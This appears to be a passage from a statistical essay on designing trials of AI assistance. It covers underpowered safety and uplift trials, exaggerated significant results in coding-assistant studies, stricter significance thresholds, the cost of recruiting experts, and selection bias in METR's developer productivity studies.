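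The pooled estimate seems the best single summary of the trial, but it carries less weight than a planned analysis would, because the researchers chose the model after they knew that success had been rare. People who look for a more sensitive analysis after a disappointing result have many to choose from, and even if they are honest, they may settle on one that shows an effect by chance. The three other models the researchers tried gave similar pooled estimates, which is some reassurance. The researchers had also preregistered a milestone short of full success for each task. The AI arm did better on three of the four milestones they reported, though none of the differences was significant.

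The pooled model also measures something different from the primary outcome. Someone who gets further on most tasks may still fail to complete the full sequence, which was the closest thing in the trial to the danger that motivated it. With only five tasks, the estimate for a "typical" task depends heavily on assumptions about how much tasks differ.

### Developers working on other people's code

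In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for the next developer to work on. Of the 151 participants, 95 percent were professional developers. In the first phase, participants submitted 76 solutions that added a feature to a web application, about half of them written with AI assistants. In the second, 75 new developers each extended a randomly assigned solution without AI. The comparison therefore measures how AI use affects the person who inherits the code, not how much it helps the person using the tool.

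The researchers wanted 128 people in the second phase, enough to detect an effect of d = 0.5. Only a third of the 449 people who signed up finished, and with 75 people in the second phase, the minimum detectable effect was about d = 0.66.

| Outcome in the second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) | 0.56 |
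| Code quality score, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) | 0.24 |
| Perceived productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) | 0.37 |

None of the differences is significant, but the table supports much stronger conclusions about quality than about time. The quality score measures how free the code is of patterns that make it hard to understand. The difference in quality was d = 0.28, and a one-sided test rules out AI-written code lowering quality by more than about 0.1 standard deviations. The times were much noisier. About half the participants took breaks, and the researchers had to rely on many people's own estimates of how long they had worked.

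Borg and colleagues used Bayesian analysis to put bounds on the effects. When the original author was a habitual AI user, the model estimated that the next developer to work on the code needed 12.6 percent less time, with an interval from 46 percent less to 33 percent more. The probability that the next developer was faster was 76 percent with a neutral prior and about 38 percent with a pessimistic one. With an optimistic prior, the speedup became significant. Because the result depends so much on the prior, the data leave the effect on time largely unresolved, as the researchers acknowledged. They described the result as "consistent with a null effect", but it is also consistent with the next developer needing a third more time. The quality estimate, a gain of 0.10 points with an interval from 0.02 to 0.19, changed little with the choice of prior.

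Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow, because 41 of the 75 developers shared their starting code with at least one other person. Their results were probably related, but the significance tests treated them as independent. The intervals are also hard to interpret because the first-phase developers chose whether to use AI, so the code written with AI and the code written without it came from different kinds of people. For example, the AI group had more Java beginners. The Bayesian model adjusts for Java skill and AI experience, but random assignment in the second phase can't remove other differences between the two groups of first-phase developers.

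Borg and colleagues advised industry that developers who like working with AI assistants "should continue doing so". That seems reasonable for code quality on a small application, but the trial was too small to offer much reassurance about how long the code takes to maintain.

### When a null result serves as reassurance

In a trial meant to show a benefit, low power mostly hurts the people who want a positive result. A company that tests its new drug on too few patients will probably fail to show that it works, so it has a reason to run a bigger trial. When a trial tests whether AI creates a danger, an AI developer has the opposite incentive, because a small trial will probably find no significant difference, which is the result the developer would prefer.

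RAND's trial of attack planning is an extreme case, because a randomization test that respected its four scenarios could not have given a p-value below 0.125. A null result on that test was therefore certain before the teams started work. The Active Site trial was far better, but by its researchers' calculation, it had a 64 percent chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success. Conventional error rates make this problem worse because they allow a higher chance of a miss than of a false alarm, which is backward if missing a danger does more harm.

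The null result is still a reason to worry less about AI assistance, but it does not rule out a large effect. Given nine successes in total, a split of four with AI and five without is about 2.4 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds of success. Someone who considered these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should now put the chance of a doubling at about 30 percent. If the alternative to no effect is a tripling of the odds, the same calculation gives about 14 percent.

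Experts seem to have reacted in roughly this way. Before seeing the results, specialists and forecasters with strong track records predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), reported that the outcome surprised most of them and led several people to revise their risk estimates "somewhat downwards". The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that their forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together. However, they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so the trial may explain only part of this convergence.

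The same METR post argues that a trial like this can't be the only basis for judging risk, partly because it may understate what AI can do for people outside the laboratory. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, 40 percent of the AI arm never uploaded an image, though it isn't clear that images would have helped. Other developers may need months to build useful tools on top of a new model. The confidence interval covers only chance variation, so it wouldn't reflect any of this.

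A one-sided equivalence test would be better because it puts the burden of proof on showing that the AI is safe. Researchers would name the largest acceptable increase in advance and treat the AI as risky until the confidence interval excluded it. Small trials would usually fail this test, so a developer who wanted reassurance would have to pay for a larger one. The Active Site trial passes with a margin of 15 percentage points but fails if the margin is a doubling of the success rate. If AI had no effect and 6.6 percent of people succeeded without it, excluding a doubling would take roughly 360 people per arm.

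How strict the margin should be depends partly on whether the decision is reversible. METR's post suggests that a few months of elevated risk may be tolerable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, if misuse is unlikely, because the developer can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial. Nobody can do that once a model's weights are public.

Even a strict margin does not protect against a badly run trial. If people in the AI arm hardly use the tool, or people in the control group use it secretly, the arms become more alike and the effect looks smaller. This makes it harder for a sponsor to prove a benefit, but in a safety trial it makes the tool look safer than it is. Adding participants makes the estimate more precise without removing this bias. Active Site blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, and in exit surveys only four of the 76 people in that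 group reported using AI, all of them occasionally. Excluding those four did not change any conclusion.

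## Why significant results from small trials tend to be too large

When a small trial finds a significant effect, the estimate is probably too large. Suppose an AI assistant really saves ten minutes on the one-hour contract review. In the trial with eight lawyers per arm, the standard error is ten minutes, so an estimate has to exceed about 21 minutes to be significant. That is more than twice the true saving, so the result will be significant only if chance inflates the estimate, for example by putting several fast lawyers in the AI arm. Anyone who hears only about significant results will hear that the assistant saves more than 21 minutes.

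Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Over many repetitions of the trial, the estimates would still average ten minutes, so randomization hasn't failed. The bias appears when researchers, journals or journalists report only the significant estimates. It is very small in large trials. If the standard error were 2 minutes, an estimate would have to exceed about 4 minutes to be significant, and nearly every estimate would, including the ones that are too low.

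### Errors of magnitude and errors of sign

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposes two measures of how misleading a significant result is likely to be. Both describe what would happen if the trial were repeated many times, given an assumed true effect. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect. The sign error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction.

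Write δ for the true effect divided by the standard error, Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and φ(x) for its height at x. Then

power = Φ(δ − 1.96) + Φ(−δ − 1.96)

sign error rate = Φ(−δ − 1.96) / power

exaggeration ratio = 1 − 2 × sign error rate + (φ(δ − 1.96) + φ(δ + 1.96)) / (δ × power)

Gelman and Carlin computed the exaggeration ratio by simulation, and Lu, Qiu and Deng later derived an exact expression in *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing*. All three quantities depend only on δ. With 80 percent power, the exaggeration ratio is 1.12 and a significant result has about a one-in-a-million chance of having the wrong sign. According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50 percent, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below about 10 percent.

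Suppose AI saves experts 8 percent of their time, and a trial has a standard error of 0.079 on the log scale, as METR's 2025 trial did. The log time ratio is −0.083, so δ is 1.06. Only a saving of at least 14 percent or a slowdown of at least 17 percent would be significant. In a thousand such trials, about 184 would be significant. All but one or two of those would show a saving, with an average of 18 percent. The other 816 would average a saving of about 6 percent, which is slightly too low.

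| True saving | Standard error | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.079 | 18% | 18% | 2.4 | 0.7% |
| 8% | 0.158 | 8% | 32% | 4.5 | 8% |
| 20% | 0.079 | 81% | 22% | 1.1 | about 1 in a million |
| 20% | 0.158 | 29% | 34% | 1.8 | 0.1% |

*Ratios are on the log scale. The average estimate ignores sign and is converted back to a percentage.*

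A trial with a quarter as many tasks has twice the standard error, which nearly doubles the exaggeration and makes wrong signs about eleven times as common. In the noisier trial, significant estimates average a saving of about a third whether the true saving is 8 percent or 20 percent. The size of a significant estimate from a very noisy trial therefore depends more on the trial's standard error than on the AI's true effect.

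Selecting for significance also makes confidence intervals less reliable. If the true saving is 8 percent, the 95 percent confidence intervals from significant trials contain it only 86 percent of the time when the standard error is 0.079, and 62 percent of the time when it is 0.158.

These calculations require an assumed true effect. Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the trial, since an exaggerated estimate makes the trial that produced it look well powered. One of their examples is a study of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents (p = 0.015). If the true difference were 8 points, the study would have about 68 percent power. But earlier research had found that most influences on the sex ratio shift it by about a point or less. If the true difference were 0.3 points, significant estimates would be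 25 times too large on average, and about 40 percent would have the wrong sign.

A skeptic can abuse this method by assuming a tiny true effect, which makes any result look unreliable. Dividing a trial's estimate by the exaggeration ratio also doesn't reliably correct it, because the ratio is an average over many trials, and any single estimate might be inflated by much more or much less. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, said that he wouldn't typically use these tools because he would rather not summarize results by statistical significance. The tools seem most useful as a warning about how much a given design could exaggerate an effect.

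The warning also applies to medical research. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median power in a collection of randomized medical trials was 13 percent, which corresponds to an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9.

### Three trials of coding assistants

If small early trials overestimate effects, larger and later trials should find smaller ones. Trials of coding assistants provide a rough test of this. The trials described here took place between 2022 and 2024 and used tools that newer ones have since replaced, so we can infer little about current tools from their estimates.

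*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the earliest of these trials. The researchers recruited 95 programmers on the freelancing site Upwork to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Faster work earned more, from $20 for taking over two and a half hours to $160 for finishing within half an hour. The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to use GitHub Copilot and 50 to work without it, and 35 in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without took 161, a saving of 55.8 percent (confidence interval 21 to 89 percent, p = 0.0017).

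This comparison leaves out the 25 people who didn't finish, ten with Copilot and fifteen without, so randomization doesn't fully protect it from bias. The trial understates the benefit if Copilot helped some slow programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, and overstates it if slow programmers were more likely to quit with Copilot than without it. Four people in the control group, and none in the Copilot group, took more than 300 minutes, but Peng and colleagues report that the result still held without them.

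For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) at Google based a harder task on this one. They asked 96 of the company's engineers to add a logging service to existing code, starting from ten files with 474 lines. Half could use three AI features in Google's own code editor. Engineers with the AI features took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the others, and a test on the logarithms of the times gave p = 0.038. When the researchers adjusted for seniority and for how much each engineer normally codes, the estimated time saving was 21 percent, with an interval from 40 percent less time to 3 percent more (p = 0.086).

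The abstract says that AI "significantly shortened" the time, although the researchers' best estimate isn't significant. They also describe the trial as adequately powered for the main effect. With a standard deviation of 0.69 in the log times, a trial with 48 people per arm could reliably detect a saving of about a third or more. If the true saving was 21 percent, the trial had only about 40 percent power.

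The field experiments by Cui and colleagues at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer measured pull requests per week, a noisy outcome, instead of task times. Developers who adopted Copilot submitted an estimated 27 percent more pull requests at Microsoft, 18 percent more at Accenture and 54 percent more at the manufacturer. The average, weighted toward the more precise estimates, is 26 percent, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. If tasks got faster and nothing else changed, 26 percent more output would correspond to 21 percent less time per task, the same as Google's estimate.

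| Trial | Developers compared | Outcome | Time saved per task (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 70 | Time to write a small web server | 56% (21% to 89%) | 0.0017 |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 | Time to extend existing code | 21% (−3% to 40%) | 0.086 |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 | Pull requests per week | 21% (6% to 32%), converted | 0.011 |

*The last row's conversion and p-value are calculated from the published estimate and standard error.*

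The pattern fits the winner's curse. The interval in the first trial implies a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so an estimated saving had to be about 34 percent or more to be significant. If Copilot's true saving on that task was 21 percent, significant estimates would have averaged 44 percent, and about one in ten would have been as high as Peng and colleagues' estimate. Exaggeration could therefore explain most of the gap, but it would have to be larger than is typical to explain all of it.

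There are other good explanations for the gap. Writing a small program from scratch is close to an ideal case for a tool that completes code, while Google's engineers had to understand unfamiliar files and internal systems. Paradis and colleagues thought the gap came mainly from the participants, since freelancers on Upwork probably vary more in experience and expertise than Google's staff. Cui and colleagues pointed out that coding is only part of a developer's job, and that developers may spend only some of the time they save on more coding. The trials differ in task, tool, participants and measure, so nobody can work out how much of the gap is exaggeration. Only a larger trial of the original task with the original tool could have shown that. The 56 percent estimate was probably too high even for those freelancers, but Copilot probably did speed them up, since the estimate is more than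 three standard errors from zero.

Significant results from the field experiments can also be too large, even though the experiments included thousands of developers. Cui and colleagues reported a 26 percent increase with a standard error of 10.3 points, so an estimate had to exceed 20 percent to be significant. If the true increase had been 10 percent, significant estimates would still have averaged about 26 percent.

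Their result also depends on choices they could reasonably have made differently. The pooled estimate gives more weight to periods when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot, which is sensible because those periods provide the most information. Without the weights, the estimate is 19 percent with a standard error of 15, which isn't significant. The increase in commits, which are smaller code updates, was 14 percent with a standard error of 10. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42 percent of its participants. Among the 204 who remained, the estimate was a 39 percent drop in pull requests, with a standard error of 37. Including this experiment lowers the pooled increase to 21 percent. The companies ran the experiments for their own business decisions, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody preregistered them by publishing an analysis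 plan in advance. They report all of these alternatives, so readers can see how fragile the significance is.

Reviews of the wider literature can't settle whether small trials have exaggerated the gains from AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), puts the average gain at 17 percent across many kinds of work and finds some evidence of larger gains in experiments than in quasi-experiments, which lack random assignment. Small experiments may have exaggerated the gains, or experimenters may have chosen tasks that suit AI. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, found that most studies weren't preregistered and that their quality was mixed. It calls its findings robust because studies' risk of bias didn't significantly predict the size of their productivity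 effects (p = 0.089). With so few studies, that test could easily have missed a real relationship.

### A stricter threshold

One response is to demand stronger evidence. In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) proposed lowering the threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. Kelly and colleagues set the same threshold in their May 2026 guidelines for AI trials, but would accept a looser one for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They also recommend describing evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong rather than as significant or nonsignificant. For planning trials in a field with no benchmark, they recommend assuming an effect of d = 0.3 to 0.4, partly because published effects are likely to be inflated.

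It is easy to work out what this requires. A p-value of 0.005 corresponds to an estimate 2.81 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96. The multiple of 2.8 in the earlier sample-size formula therefore becomes 3.65, which gives

n = 2 × 3.65² / d² ≈ 27/d²

| Planned effect | People per arm at 0.05 | People per arm at 0.005 | Total at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.4 | 98 | about 170 | about 340 |
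| d = 0.3 | 174 | about 300 | about 600 |

In Google's trial, where log times had a standard deviation of 0.69, these effects would be time savings of 24 and 19 percent. A trial planned under the guidelines to detect an effect of roughly the size Google found would therefore have needed 3.5 to 6 times as many engineers.

The main argument for the stricter threshold is that it reduces false positives. Suppose researchers test ten nonexistent effects for every real one, always with 80 percent power. Then 38 percent of their significant findings are false at the 0.05 threshold, compared with 6 percent at 0.005. The Center for Open Science's *We should redefine statistical significance* says that false positive rates would typically fall by more than half under realistic assumptions, and that researchers would save resources by not building on false findings. Kelly and colleagues add that early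 trials of AI set precedents, and that researchers in this field have many choices, from prompts to statistical models, any of which can produce a significant result by chance.

AI assistance probably has some effect on most tasks, even if it's small or negative, so a trial is unlikely to be testing a true effect of exactly zero. A badly inflated estimate of a real effect is therefore a more common danger than a false positive. A stricter significance threshold reduces that danger only if trials also get bigger.

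*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) warns that a stricter significance threshold makes exaggeration worse if trials don't get larger. The paper proves that exaggeration grows as power falls, and a stricter threshold lowers power. In the earlier example, with a true saving of 8 percent and a standard error of 0.079, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 cuts power from 18 to 4 percent and raises the exaggeration ratio from 2.4 to 3.0. Of the three coding trials' headline estimates, only the 56 percent saving has a p-value below 0.005. A reader who applied the stricter threshold to all three would keep only the smallest trial, which has the largest and probably most inflated estimate.

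Trials of specialists often can't be made larger. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues examined had a median of 110 participants, between a fifth and a third of what the guidelines call for. With eight experts per arm, lowering the significance threshold to p < 0.005 would raise the minimum detectable effect from d = 1.5 to d = 2.1. *Lowering the threshold of statistical significance to p < 0.005* describes a similar problem in political science, where researchers can't collect more history to enlarge their datasets. It also notes that the proposal's supporters don't want the new threshold to decide what gets published, but that journals have used significance that way before. If journals did the same with AI trials, they would exclude nearly every trial of specialists. Companies and regulators would still have to make decisions about AI and expert work, with even less evidence.

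This objection is weaker for within-person designs. If half the variance in task times comes from lasting differences between people, detecting d = 0.4 at the 0.005 level takes about 170 tasks, and d = 0.3 takes about 300. Sixteen experts could reach those totals with 11 to 19 tasks each. The result would meet the standard, but it would apply only to those sixteen people unless AI's effect varied little between experts. Kelly and colleagues concede that smaller teams may find their guidelines hard to follow, and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

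It seems sensible to use the 0.005 threshold to limit what researchers claim, not which trials they run. A trial of twelve surgeons with p = 0.03 would then count as suggestive, and its estimate would probably be too high.

### Ways to limit exaggeration without more participants

Preregistration helps because it commits researchers to one main outcome and one analysis before they see the data. They can't then pick whichever result is significant, and others can find out about trials that were never published. But preregistration doesn't make a trial less noisy, so if readers pay attention only to the preregistered trials with significant results, those estimates will still be inflated.

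Exaggeration comes from discarding nonsignificant results, so reporting every estimate with its interval, whatever the p-value, addresses the cause. Kelly and colleagues ask for this in the original units as well as in standard deviations. It would also help if people quoted the interval, because "Copilot saved between 21 and 89 percent of the time" is much harder to misread than "Copilot made developers 56 percent faster".

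Researchers can also shrink an estimate toward what they considered plausible before the trial. They use the partial pooling formula, with zero in place of the group average and the prior's standard deviation in place of τ. A prior standard deviation of 0.2, for example, means they thought there was about a two-thirds chance that the effect lay between an 18 percent saving and a 22 percent slowdown. With that prior, an estimated saving of 32 percent with a standard error of 0.158 shrinks to about 21 percent. Google's estimate of a 21 percent saving, with a standard error of 0.14, shrinks to about 15 percent.

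Shrinkage applies to estimates whether or not they are significant, and it corrects noisy trials the most. But the corrected estimate depends on the prior, heavily so when the trial is small. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) cautions that a poorly chosen prior can leave the exaggeration largely in place, or increase it if the prior is too optimistic. This is a serious risk in AI research because the obvious source for a prior is the published literature, where reported effects may already be inflated. Trying both a skeptical prior and an enthusiastic one at least shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

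Replication is the most convincing remedy. Even a small repeat of the trial avoids the winner's curse, as long as the researchers report the result whatever it is. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence from the social and behavioral sciences that effects in replications are typically less than half the size of the originals. With AI, an exact repeat is rarely possible for long, because the model may change or disappear within a year. If a new trial finds a smaller effect with a newer tool, it remains unclear whether the first estimate was inflated.

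Several small trials can give a precise estimate when combined, if they're similar enough. Detecting an 8 percent saving with 80 percent power, at the usual 0.05 level, would take about seven trials with a standard error of 0.079 each, or 28 with a standard error of 0.158, and more if the true effect differed between trials. The nonsignificant trials have to be included. An analyst who combined only the significant trials with a standard error of 0.079 would get an estimate of about 18 percent, and adding more significant trials would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 8 percent.

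## Recruiting specialists: cost, supply and who agrees to take part

Replications and larger trials need more experts, who are expensive. Researchers also have to persuade them to do some of their work without AI. METR persuaded sixteen developers to do this in early 2025. When it tried again later that year, so many developers objected to working without AI that METR considered the results unreliable.

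### The price of an expert's time

Becker and colleagues paid the developers in METR's first trial $150 an hour. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, so the work came to about 490 hours and cost roughly $74,000, or $300 per task. Calls, interviews and drawing up task lists took each developer less than five hours, which adds at most $12,000. METR also paid three developers whose results it excluded. Two worked on projects that had paused development, and the third had cheated extensively on the first set of tasks.

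METR probably paid developers less than it would have for assigned tasks, because they were improving their own projects. They picked tasks they already wanted to do, so the pay only had to make up for the record-keeping and for giving up AI on about half of the tasks. A trial that assigns tasks also has to pay participants enough to give up whatever else they could do with the time.

Surveys can also be fairly expensive. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI and paid about 70 percent of them an average of $200 each. The payments totaled about $49,000, two thirds of the amount paid for tasks in the first trial.

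| Study | Participants | Work | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, first METR trial | 16 open-source developers | Their own tasks, about 31 hours each | $150 an hour |
| METR, second study | 57 open-source developers | Their own tasks | $50 an hour |
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelance programmers | One small web server | $20 to $160, more for faster work |
| METR, survey | 349 technical workers | A questionnaire | $200 on average, if paid |
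| Becker and colleagues, forecasts | Economists and machine learning experts | Predicting the first trial's result | Up to $50, more for accuracy |

The freelancers had a strong reason to hurry. Anyone who finished in half an hour earned the equivalent of $320 an hour, and anyone who took more than two and a half hours earned less than $8 an hour. Becker and colleagues decided against bonuses for completed tasks because developers might have split their work into smaller pieces or lowered their standards.

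Besides money, METR needed people with years of experience on a large project. It looked for them through professional networks, on Reddit and among recent contributors to popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Fifty-one people filled in a survey to express interest. METR selected about 20 who knew their project well and had the time, and the results include 16 of them.

Only about 2 percent of the strangers METR emailed about its 2026 survey responded. At that rate, finding 51 interested developers would take about 2,550 emails. METR's staff and their contacts responded far more often, so they are easier to recruit, but they may not be typical. METR's own employees reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in the survey, and METR suspects that they had its earlier findings about overestimation in mind.

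Since each recruit costs something before doing any useful work, it pays to give each one several tasks. Write c for the fixed cost of a participant and t for the cost of a task, both in hours. If the aim is to estimate the effect on experts in general, the earlier formula for the standard error implies that the cheapest number of tasks per person is

m = (2σ/τ) × √(c/t)

where σ is again the noise in a single task and τ the variation in AI's effect across experts. With the noise in METR's first trial (0.62), a τ of 0.2, five fixed hours per person and two-hour tasks, this gives about ten tasks each. METR's average of 15 would cost only about 3 percent more for the same precision. If finding each person took the equivalent of another 15 hours, the best number would rise to about 20.

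### Law students instead of lawyers

Many researchers can't afford the people they most want to study. Paskov and colleagues, a team led by researchers at RAND, heard this repeatedly in interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them. The team approached 53 people, whom it found through published studies and interviewees' suggestions. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted 30 to 70 minutes. Two researchers coded each transcript for recurring themes.

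One interviewee who had studied AI in legal work recruited law students because "lawyers' time at law firms is pretty costly" and the budget ran out. Others needed people with narrow technical expertise, or wanted to learn about attackers, whom nobody can recruit. They used students or professionals instead, whose motives differ from attackers'. Most of the studies used convenience samples, meaning people the researchers could reach through partner organizations, social media or direct invitations.

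Recruitment also limited the interviews. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 worked at institutions in the United States and only one worked at an AI company, despite repeated invitations to others. The findings may therefore miss much of what companies have learned from their internal trials.

Replacing lawyers with students can still be a sensible choice. Suppose an hour of a lawyer's time costs five times as much as an hour of a student's, so the budget for the earlier trial with 16 lawyers would pay for 80 students. If the students' review times vary as much as the lawyers', the standard error falls from 10 minutes to 4.5. But the students' average saving may differ from the lawyers', and this difference is a bias if the question is about lawyers. Bias and chance combine into a typical error of

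typical error = √(standard error² + bias²)

By this measure, the student trial is better value unless the time AI saves differs between the two groups by more than about 9 minutes.

The student trial looks more reliable than it is, because its confidence interval allows only for chance and not for differences between students and lawyers. If AI saved students 15 minutes and lawyers 5, the student trial would have about a 91 percent chance of finding a significant saving. A law firm that relied on the result would probably expect about three times the real benefit. It is plausible that students would save more time than lawyers, since several studies have found that AI helps less skilled workers more.

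Paskov and colleagues also describe researchers who deliberately choose a more uniform group to reduce variation or keep people from dropping out. Cutting the standard deviation by 30 percent halves the number of participants a trial needs, but the result then applies to a narrower set of people. Readers may not notice this restriction if it appears only in the methods section.

### METR's second study

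METR ran its second study, with much the same design as the first, to find out whether newer AI tools still slowed developers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they came to distrust the data.

The new study was much larger, with more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of its 57 developers had taken part in the first trial, and the rest came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. If tasks again averaged two hours, 800 of them would cost about $80,000, roughly the same as the first trial for more than three times as many tasks.

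The estimated time saving was 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, and neither was significant. With the same noise as in the first trial, 800 tasks would give a standard error of about 0.044 on the log scale. The two published intervals imply about 0.058 for all the developers together, so the extra tasks improved precision less than METR might have hoped. This could be because the projects were more varied, or because developers who ran AI agents while doing other work couldn't measure their time accurately.

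The bigger problem was selection, both of developers and of tasks. More developers than before said they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and some stayed out of the study for that reason. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

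All of this made the remaining tasks unrepresentative, but it happened before the coin flip, so the comparison on those tasks was still fair. Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is more serious because it can bias the comparison itself. Some developers also reported that the quality of their work, including the amount of tests and documentation, differed between the conditions, so the times don't always refer to equivalent work.

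METR concluded that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit of AI for these developers. The estimates do seem more likely to be too low than too high, but the argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI will speed up. In the first trial, they misjudged the average effect by about 40 percentage points. They may be better at ranking tasks by time saved than at predicting the amount. TFD did find a somewhat larger speedup on tasks where developers expected to save at least an hour, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

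METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this trial method "now unreliable" and says the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". The measurements alone are weak evidence of acceleration, since combining the two groups gives a time saving of about 6 percent with a p-value of about 0.25. METR bases its belief that AI now helps more than it did in early 2025 mostly on conversations with developers and reasoning about the missing tasks.

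### Why more tasks would not have helped

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval, but if the sample is biased, the interval narrows around the wrong value. Suppose developers have 100 tasks, and AI saves 5 percent of the time on 80 of them and 50 percent on the other 20. Averaged on the log scale, as in METR's analysis, the true saving is 16 percent. If the developers keep 15 of the 20 tasks that gain most out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining 85 is only 8.5 percent.

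The size of the bias follows from a simple formula:

bias = share of tasks withheld × (average effect on withheld tasks − average effect on submitted tasks)

It doesn't include the number of tasks in the trial. The table shows what happens as the trial grows, with the same noise as in METR's first trial.

| Tasks in the trial | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains the true 16% saving |
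|---|---|---|
| 250 | 22% saving to 7% slowdown | 79% |
| 1,000 | 15% saving to 1% saving | 36% |
| 4,000 | 12% saving to 5% saving | less than 1% |

The small trial would at least leave people uncertain about the effect. The 4,000-task trial would cost $1.2 million at $300 per task, and its narrow interval would almost certainly exclude the true effect.

A few tasks with extreme gains can change the result a great deal. Suppose a developer submits 19 two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5 percent, and withholds one that would take 20 hours unaided and 2 with AI. Including that task would raise the average saving per task from 5 to about 9 percent. It would raise the saving in total working time from 5 to 34 percent, since all 20 tasks would take 58 hours without AI and about 38 with it.

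The size of the bias in METR's study is hard to estimate because the survey counted developers who held back some tasks but didn't measure the share of tasks they held back. If 40 percent of the developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, a tenth of all tasks would be missing. If AI would have saved 55 percent of the time on those, the true saving for the 47 new developers would be about 11 percent instead of 4. Even that would be far below the threefold speedup that the median worker in METR's survey reported. The study is also missing developers who refused to join, and nobody knows how much AI helps them.

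### What it takes to get people to work without AI

A simple model helps explain why the pay cut and better AI tools probably made this problem worse together. Suppose a developer plans to do a task with AI anyway and expects AI to make it r times faster. Submitting the task to the study earns p dollars for every hour it takes, but there is a 50 percent chance that the developer will have to do it without AI, which takes r times as long. If the developer values an hour at v dollars, submitting the task is worthwhile when

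v < p × (r + 1)/(r − 1)

If a study pays $50 an hour, a developer who values an hour at $100 would submit only tasks that AI speeds up less than threefold. At $150 an hour, the same developer would submit every task, because the pay more than covers the extra time. Low pay therefore excludes the tasks with the largest expected gains first, and it excludes more tasks as tools improve.

Based on its interviews and surveys, METR attributes most of the increase in selection to developers' higher expectations of AI and less to the lower pay. The two changed at about the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. Offering new recruits randomly assigned hourly rates would show how much pay affects who joins and what they submit.

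METR notes that trials may become more expensive as doing tasks without AI takes more and more extra effort. Suppose researchers pay someone to do two tasks, one with AI and one without, and each would take two hours with AI. If AI made no difference, they would pay for four hours of work. If AI tripled people's speed, the task done without it would take six hours, and they would pay for eight hours in total.

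The survey also asked how much people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 percent of their salary, or about $3,500 for someone earning $12,000 a month. METR regards the evidence as weak because the question was hypothetical, the answers varied enormously, and an AI model had estimated the salaries. METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that participants will lose access for a month. That would give a better idea of what a trial has to pay for a month of unaided work.

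### METR's proposed remedies

METR has proposed several changes, and each fixes part of the problem at some cost to the rest of the design.

| Change | Bias | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Fewer refusals and withheld tasks | Lower, unless the budget grows | Higher per hour |
| Fixed tasks chosen by the researchers | Nobody can withhold a task, but people can still refuse to join | Lower if each person does only one task | Researchers must design the tasks and pay for work that participants don't need done |
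| Assigning each developer to AI or no AI throughout | Less withholding of tasks, but more refusals | Lower | Higher, because the trial needs more developers |

Higher pay is the easiest remedy to evaluate. With $80,000 and two-hour tasks, METR could buy 800 tasks at $50 an hour or about 267 at $150. If the results were as noisy as in the first trial, the standard error would be 0.044 with 800 tasks and 0.076 with 267. If the higher pay removed the selection bias completely, the smaller trial would have the lower typical error whenever the bias at $50 an hour exceeded about 6 percent. The bias in METR's second study could easily have been that large, so the lower rate may have produced a less accurate estimate for the same money. Higher pay probably wouldn't remove all of the bias, though, since some people simply dislike working without AI.

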